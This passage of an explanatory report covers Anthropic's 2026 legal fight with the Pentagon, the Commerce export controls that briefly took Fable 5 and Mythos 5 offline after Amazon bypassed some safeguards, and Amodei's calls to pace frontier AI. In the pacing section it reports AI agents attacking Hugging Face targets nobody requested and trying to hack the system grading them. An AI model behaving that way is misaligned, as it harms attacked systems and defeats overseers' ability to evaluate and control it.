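Her decision did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The government had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

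### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The designation under the 2018 act stayed in force throughout. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it during the case. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that they also said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" about what counts as a supply-chain risk and what is urgent enough to justify the shortened procedure.

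At the hearing on May 19, Sharon Swingle, representing the government, argued that the main issue was trust. She said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Kelly Dunbar, representing Anthropic, replied that a department that distrusted Claude could simply stop buying it (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, saw no evidence of a supply-chain risk and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to AP (2026).

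The Pentagon, which had acted without first hearing from Anthropic, reaffirmed the designation on June 3. Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The company filed a second petition, against the reaffirmation, and the court combined the two cases.

On September 25 the court ruled 2 to 1 against Anthropic. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Katsas considered the secretary responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems created a risk that the law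 covers. On this reasoning, the Pentagon did not have to wait for Anthropic to interfere with an operation.

Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Kevin Frazier agreed with Anthropic on that question, though his advice on Amodei's policy essay was skeptical of the company's interests. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), he objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words described different threats.

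The two courts' readings of the statutes can both be correct, because Lin was applying a law about adversaries and the D.C. Circuit was applying one about "any person". Their constitutional conclusions are harder to reconcile, because both courts considered whether, in the same events, the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic and denied it a fair process. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under the 2018 act, which it could uphold without approving Trump's government-wide instruction or Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

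On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

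The rehearing request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a different result. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, so a victory might restore the company's right to compete for contracts without bringing back the work it had lost.

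### Refusing a supplier or punishing a critic

Everyone in the case accepted that the Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms. Lin and Anthropic's lawyer both said so, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Elected officials, not an AI company's executives, answer for military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that commanders face too much uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

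That argument supports ending the contract, but the government needs a further reason for excluding Anthropic as a security risk. Its best reason is that other companies build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon. Canceling Anthropic's own contract would leave Claude in military systems, while an exclusion that also covers contractors' work would remove it. Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules seem able to deal with risky subcontractors. Her answer shows that the Pentagon didn't justify its choice at the time, but not that a narrow exclusion would have been unreasonable.

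The broader measures are much harder to defend. Concern about weapons systems doesn't explain why a housing regulator should stop using Claude, or why a company that supplies the military shouldn't use it for unrelated work. The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act also undermines the sabotage argument. If Hegseth feared that Anthropic would secretly corrupt its models, forcing the company to supply them would have increased the danger.

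Michael's own conduct is also evidence against the government's case. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. The six-month transition is weaker evidence, because a military may need time to replace even a supplier it distrusts.

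The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, filed by Thayer, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Many of the supporters had interests of their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which joined one of the briefs, represents technology companies that could face the same treatment. After the ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned of greater uncertainty for contractors.

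The surviving designation may also affect contractors beyond its legal limits. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that did so would be complying with Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government had admitted was unauthorized.

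The evidence therefore supports both readings, each for a different part of the government's response. The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to stop buying from Anthropic, and perhaps to keep Claude out of contractors' military work. The public denunciations, the government-wide order and the attempted boycott went well beyond that, and the Pentagon's memo cites the company's criticism.

### Anthropic's policy advocacy as a motive

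Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism about military AI. It is much less certain whether officials were also punishing the company for its campaigns over state laws and chip exports.

In a February 27 memo to employees, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company hadn't supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits on military use. The memo is the most direct statement in the record linking the dispute to Anthropic's policy work, but it comes from the company's chief executive and shows only what he believed. The news site The Information published it on March 4, the day after the designations, and Lin found no sign that officials had known about it earlier.

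Some of the government's evidence concerns Anthropic's wider views. The administrative record includes Amodei's January essay and his interview with The New York Times. Michael's memo cites public statements by Amodei and others associated with the company as a reason for distrust. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "Silicon Valley ideology" and its links to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with AI risk. Trump called the company "woke", a word Sacks had used for its agenda the previous October. These remarks show hostility to what officials took to be Anthropic's politics, but they don't mention any law the company had supported or opposed.

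The timing also counts against policy advocacy as the main cause. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic its contract in July 2025, after the company angered White House staff by lobbying against the moratorium. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture. The February donation came much closer in time to the designation, but Lin did not cite it as a motive, and Hegseth's deadline concerned only the contract.

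Anthropic also claimed retaliation under the First Amendment's Petition Clause, which protects appeals to the government, including lobbying. Lin did not rule on that claim because she had already found unlawful retaliation against Anthropic's speech. Officials' earlier resentment of Anthropic may have made them more willing to punish it severely once the contract talks failed, but the public record doesn't establish that it did.

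## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models off the market

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, other federal officials began working with it again because the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model alarmed them. The cooperation broke down on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer, and the version it sold to the public did not return until July 1. Two days before the shutdown, Amodei had called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models.

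### How Mythos changed the administration's view

Mythos could find software flaws that nobody knew about, even in code that security researchers had studied for decades, and could combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Software makers can't fix a flaw until they know it exists, so whoever finds it first has the advantage. When Anthropic released Mythos in April, it therefore gave access only to 12 American technology and financial companies, which could use the model to repair their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic added about 40 American software companies after consulting US security agencies. Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing.

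Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that he raised the alarm early and worked with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to restore contact with Anthropic. Until then, officials had mostly treated warnings about AI as an excuse for regulation. The Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) already knew how to think about hacking, and they could see the danger in an existing model. By June the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) was warning of AI that could find unknown flaws and "generate working exploits" with little human input.

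Foreign governments and companies also wanted to use Mythos to check their software. Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

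Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration responded by threatening export controls. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic did not need a threat to cut off the telecommunications company. Still, some security officials had lost trust in Anthropic, and the NSA was urging emergency controls before the company released its next models.

### The executive order of June 2

Trump had been about to sign an order on advanced AI in late May, but postponed it abruptly after inviting AI executives to the White House, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. He signed a nearly identical version on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

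1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose which partners receive the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

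Participation was voluntary. Trump also specified that this part of the order did not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order was a real change for an administration that had warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy, but it covered only hacking and gave officials no new power to stop a release. The agencies had until August 1 to finish the process, and no completed framework existed when Anthropic released its new models on June 9.

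### Amodei's call for a power to block models

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on June 10, together with a legislative proposal from Anthropic. He described the transparency laws Anthropic had supported as a way to gather evidence for later rules. He believed Mythos had now provided that evidence for hacking, and he expected biological risks to follow, with AI systems escaping human control perhaps soon after.

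His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Developers whose models exceeded a computing threshold would have to submit them to qualified outside testers, who would assess four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over AI systems;
- automated AI research that could make the other three risks grow faster.

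The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorized and inspected. If they found an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas, the government could block the model or deter its release. Amodei wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" but didn't specify in the essay what form it should take. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

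Amodei welcomed Trump's order as an incremental step. His own proposal would have made testing mandatory, added three risks to the order's one, and given officials a power that Trump had just disclaimed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

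Those accusations were stronger here than against SB 53, because waiting for approval would be harder for a new developer than for an established one. The same power would apply to Anthropic's own releases, including the one from the day before.

### From release to shutdown in four days

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no safeguards were sufficient to publicly release a model this capable.

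Fable's main protection against hackers was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past the filter would usually gain nothing useful for an attack. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned at the launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

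Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about it. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy had mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and that officials had encouraged him to take it to Bessent. A person quoted in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

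Bessent, Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, met other senior officials on Friday morning. The two sides disagree about what happened next. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites officials who said they had spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave no earlier sign that it considered Fable a national security threat, and that the Commerce Department then set a 90-minute deadline. Both accounts include tense calls, so Anthropic had some chance to argue its case. It said that other available models could produce the same results, but officials weren't persuaded.

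Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company had taken both models offline by 10 p.m. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, but he did not formally ban the models.

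Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, showing controlled technical plans to a German engineer in California can be treated as sending them to Germany. Lutnick's letter applied the same idea to AI models, so a German student using Fable in Chicago would need a licence just as a user in Berlin would, and so would Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and a mistake could lead to prosecution, so it could comply immediately only by cutting off Americans as well. The Commerce Department had in effect used an export licence to order a product recall. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing the letter would force the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

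### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Tom Brown, a co-founder, reviewed the models' behavior in detail with government specialists. David Sacks wrote that weekend that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved", and that it was up to Anthropic to act next. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, and the controls were still in place.

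The same US official said Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, found the company's changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

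On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The permission covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The model with fewer safeguards returned first because officials could check a list of organizations, but with Fable they had to trust the filters to stop dangerous requests from anyone in the world.

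Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing it, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic said it had also promised to give federal evaluators earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the evaluators, and provide computing power for government research. Some of these commitments expanded testing that Anthropic had done with federal agencies for nearly two years.

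### What remained after June

Commerce withdrew the restrictions without giving up the power it had claimed. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that developers now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary process, according to S&P Global (2026). A company deciding whether to volunteer had to consider what had happened to Anthropic. In *License to model* (2026), HSF Kramer asked how voluntary the review was.

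OpenAI was the first to face that choice. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. OpenAI agreed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick still called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long-term model". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July.

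Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration met its August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework but refused to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The administration still hadn't published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the government treated developers alike.

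Anthropic kept the division between its two versions on September 1, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* observed that the administration was still relying on self-regulation at the end of that month. The United States thus had no published licensing rule for frontier models, but officials had shown that they could restrict a release by private letter or telephone.

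### The power Amodei requested and the power Lutnick used

Anthropic couldn't object to the government stopping a model, because Amodei had just written that officials should be able to block or reverse a dangerous release. The power he described differed from the one the government used mainly in procedure. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, the company repeated his position but said such decisions should go through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

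| | Amodei's proposal | The June 12 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new law on frontier models | Existing export law |
| Reason for acting | Unacceptable risk in one of four named areas | National security, with no specific reason in the letter |
| Evidence | Assessment by a qualified outside tester | Amazon's report and an unpublished government assessment |
| Notice | Testing required by law | 90 minutes, by the account of a source familiar with Anthropic |
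| Protection against error | Safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, not yet specified | An application for a licence, or negotiation |

Lutnick shut down a service used worldwide with an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. These letters let the government stop a suspicious shipment quickly. Just Security notes that Commerce has regularly sent them to companies that export semiconductors to China. Kessler told the House committee that they don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary licence decisions do.

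The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence uses by a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted people of every foreign nationality. He also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That statute fits Mythos better, but it supports the order only if using a model counts as exporting it.

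A deemed export requires the "release" of technology. Fable's users send it questions and receive answers without seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. Commerce's best argument that using Fable involves a release would be that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing. However, the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of software that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of copying therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make use of the model a deemed export.

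Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also violate the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as protected speech. On June 18, House members questioned Commerce about this new use of its authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion LegalTech sued in federal court on June 23 to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court little time to decide whether they had been lawful.

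Anthropic negotiated instead. A court victory might have taken months, while the company's best models earned nothing and its competitors kept selling theirs. A company facing such losses may accept an agency's terms before a judge examines them, so even an agency with a weak legal case can get much of what it wants.

Amodei also didn't say in his essay who would hear a developer's appeal, or whether a model could stay on the market during one. Anthropic's October draft bill partly resolved this by leaving the decision to a federal court.

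### Whether the controls were prudent

The administration's best argument is that it could restore access later if it had overreacted, but it couldn't undo an attack on banks or power grids. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards. Within two days of Anthropic releasing one, another company bypassed some of its safeguards, and officials couldn't know how much further a determined attacker might get. Officials reportedly also feared that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through Fable, though The Next Web stresses that this rests on anonymous sources.

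The government also had few alternatives, because Congress had given no agency the power to recall a model and the voluntary process wasn't ready. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied". Anthropic had already damaged officials' confidence by expanding access to Mythos. One source said the company at first refused to do anything in response to Amazon's report, but a source close to Anthropic denied this.

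The main evidence against the controls is that Amazon's technique apparently revealed no abilities that other models lacked. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem. These findings show that the abilities Amazon exposed weren't unusually dangerous, but not that Fable's safeguards would have stopped a more serious technique, which was the harder question for officials.

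Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment. But the letter came about a day after Jassy called Bessent, so any new tests prompted by the call must have been quick. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers considered both the original safeguards and the new ones "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the US official's account, in which CAISI rejected the company's first changes. Without the government's assessment, outsiders can't tell whether its testers thought Fable was unsafe on June 12 or only wanted improvements before its return.

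Some of the officials' reasoning would also apply to every frontier model. One complained to Axios that Anthropic released Fable knowing somebody might bypass its safeguards, but security experts know of no technical fix that makes any model completely resistant. Another complaint was that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order, which was voluntary and had no review process yet. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. If so, officials needed strong new evidence to reverse themselves three days later.

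It is less clear that officials singled out Anthropic. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it could reproduce what worried them about Fable, and Jassy had warned Bessent about all frontier models. Officials gave Anthropic a legal order but later only asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. On the other hand, Fable was built on a more powerful model than GPT-5.5. It was also already on the market, whereas officials could ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because it hadn't been released yet. They were willing to limit a model from a company with much better relations with the White House, which suggests their concern about hacking was real.

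The administration's personal complaints are the strongest sign that politics affected how it treated Anthropic. Sources told Axios that the company hadn't learned to speak to the administration and that it had enlisted a security expert whom officials considered a "radical Democrat". One source thought that if perfect safeguards were impossible, an "attitude fix" might be enough. These complaints are unrelated to whether a criminal could use Fable to break into a bank. But a White House official called the Pentagon fight "completely unrelated", and none of the complaints that Axios reported concerned state laws, chip exports or Amodei's essay. Two days before the shutdown, Amodei had proposed a law that would have required officials to justify such a decision by the model's danger.

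## The call to slow frontier development and the White House response

In June 2026, Amodei asked for a law that would let officials block dangerous models. In September he went further and asked the whole industry to adopt what he called pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Several of Anthropic's largest rivals agreed with him. The White House preferred voluntary promises, and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. That charge is more serious when aimed at binding limits on development than at a disclosure law such as SB 53.

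### Amodei's essay of September 12

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In its full form, an AI system would design and train its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full self-improvement as neither achieved nor inevitable, but reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure is a crude measure of progress, because more code doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

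Amodei's second reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast, which can be checked by September 2027. Anthropic's own models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents, and he wanted every frontier developer to act as if its own models had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

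He also explained why he hadn't supported earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, he wrote, AI models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models misbehaved in ways that researchers could learn from. He thought an extra year or two of that research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

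His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives ongoing access to embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who can see what an employee sees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
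3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which must admit its supervisors by law, Anthropic invited its evaluators and could end the arrangement. Embedded evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they make the second step more practical because a company is unlikely to respect a limit if it can't check that its rivals do too.

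VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as a supporter and says Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Agreeing with an essay commits a company to little, and Amodei's second step did not specify who would slow down or by how much.

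### Whether developers need permission to slow down

In Parekh's summary, Washington called the idea a hoax. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Trump dismissed the calls for regulation and Republicans in Congress followed his lead.

Sacks was more specific. Two days after the essay, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that he had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. In an interview with CBS News, Sacks said it was up to developers to make their technology safe. This is a strong argument against any company that calls its own work reckless. No law required Anthropic to train its next model, and a board that believes a model is dangerous can cancel it.

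Amodei's difficulty was that a company slowing down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, but companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. Having good intentions is a poor defense against such a charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Developers could probably share methods for testing models without much legal risk, but an agreement to release fewer or weaker models would be much riskier. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally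 challenging" and would need government support.

Sacks's position ruled out that support, because if developers can slow down whenever they like, they need no exemption from antitrust law. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published on the conservative opinion site The Patriot Post, makes the objection most bluntly, demanding that the companies stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

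The cartel objection deserves more weight than its tone suggests. Frontier developers spend heavily to stay a few months ahead of one another. If they all agreed to go slower, each could spend less without losing its position, and customers would wait longer for better models. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a reason companies might cooperate, but the same benefit makes a cartel attractive to its members. A government could reduce the danger by setting the limit itself, so that the companies had no private agreement to abuse.

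### The memo on effective altruism

Some of Trump's allies responded by attacking Amodei personally. In the week before the White House published its own plan, officials there were passing around a memo on effective altruism, a movement to do the most good through philanthropy, which Hegseth had linked to Anthropic. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Scoop* that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote the memo.

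The adviser claimed that effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The adviser named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. The memo also covered his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led an AI safety philanthropy, and called these connections "The Anthropic knot". It listed views likely to offend conservatives, on subjects such as abortion and rights for "digital minds", but did not directly attribute them to Dario Amodei.

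Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." These denials are weak evidence against a connection, because a person can share a movement's ideas and social circle without accepting its name. But such connections wouldn't show that his forecast was wrong. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown, and the memo's account of Anthropic's origins doesn't explain why they agreed.

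Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, White House officials had advised against it. One senior official explained that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. A Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur was also hostile, telling Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' claims about AI safety were "bullshit", even though the donor had invested in an AI company.

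### The White House accord of September 29

Five days after the memo became public, Amodei joined other technology executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed. The name reflected Trump's order, signed the same day, that federal agencies replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for binding rules. Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". That morning, he had promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to matter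 more than the Industrial Revolution.

Amodei could count the outside evaluators as a partial success for his first step, and he later wrote that the accord advocated measures similar to his own across the industry. But the accord set no limit on the pace of development and no penalty for companies that broke their commitments. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks treated the matter as closer to settled and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

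That afternoon, while Altman was speaking at an OpenAI event, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside evaluator with enough access might have noticed those warnings, but under the accord nobody could have forced the company to act on them.

State law could make the promises partly enforceable. If a company wrote the accord's controls into its SB 53 safety framework, California could penalize it for ignoring them. Enforcement of Trump's voluntary pact would then depend on the kind of state law that his December 2025 order targeted.

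The administration also made some progress on Amodei's third step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which he applauded in a footnote to his next essay. The two governments would need some such channel before they could negotiate a limit, though a hotline is still far from an agreement on one.

### The five principles of November 30

Eleven weeks after his first essay, Congress had passed no new law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei therefore outlined a statute. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get there first, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed five principles, which Parekh describes in detail:

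1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, because a model can go wrong or fall into thieves' hands before its release. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run through a defined administrative process.
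3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had granted voluntarily would become a legal duty for frontier developers.
4. **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would stop developers from training or deploying models above set levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

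In September, Amodei suggested two ways to pace frontier development: the capability thresholds in his fifth principle and a cap on the computing power developers use to make models more capable. By November he preferred the thresholds, because they reward a developer for making its models safer. Parekh points out that the thresholds also avoid directly reducing demand for Nvidia's chips, as a computing cap would have done. He describes the second and fifth principles together as something close to a license to train.

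A statute also avoids much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same legal limit haven't agreed with each other to restrict competition. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

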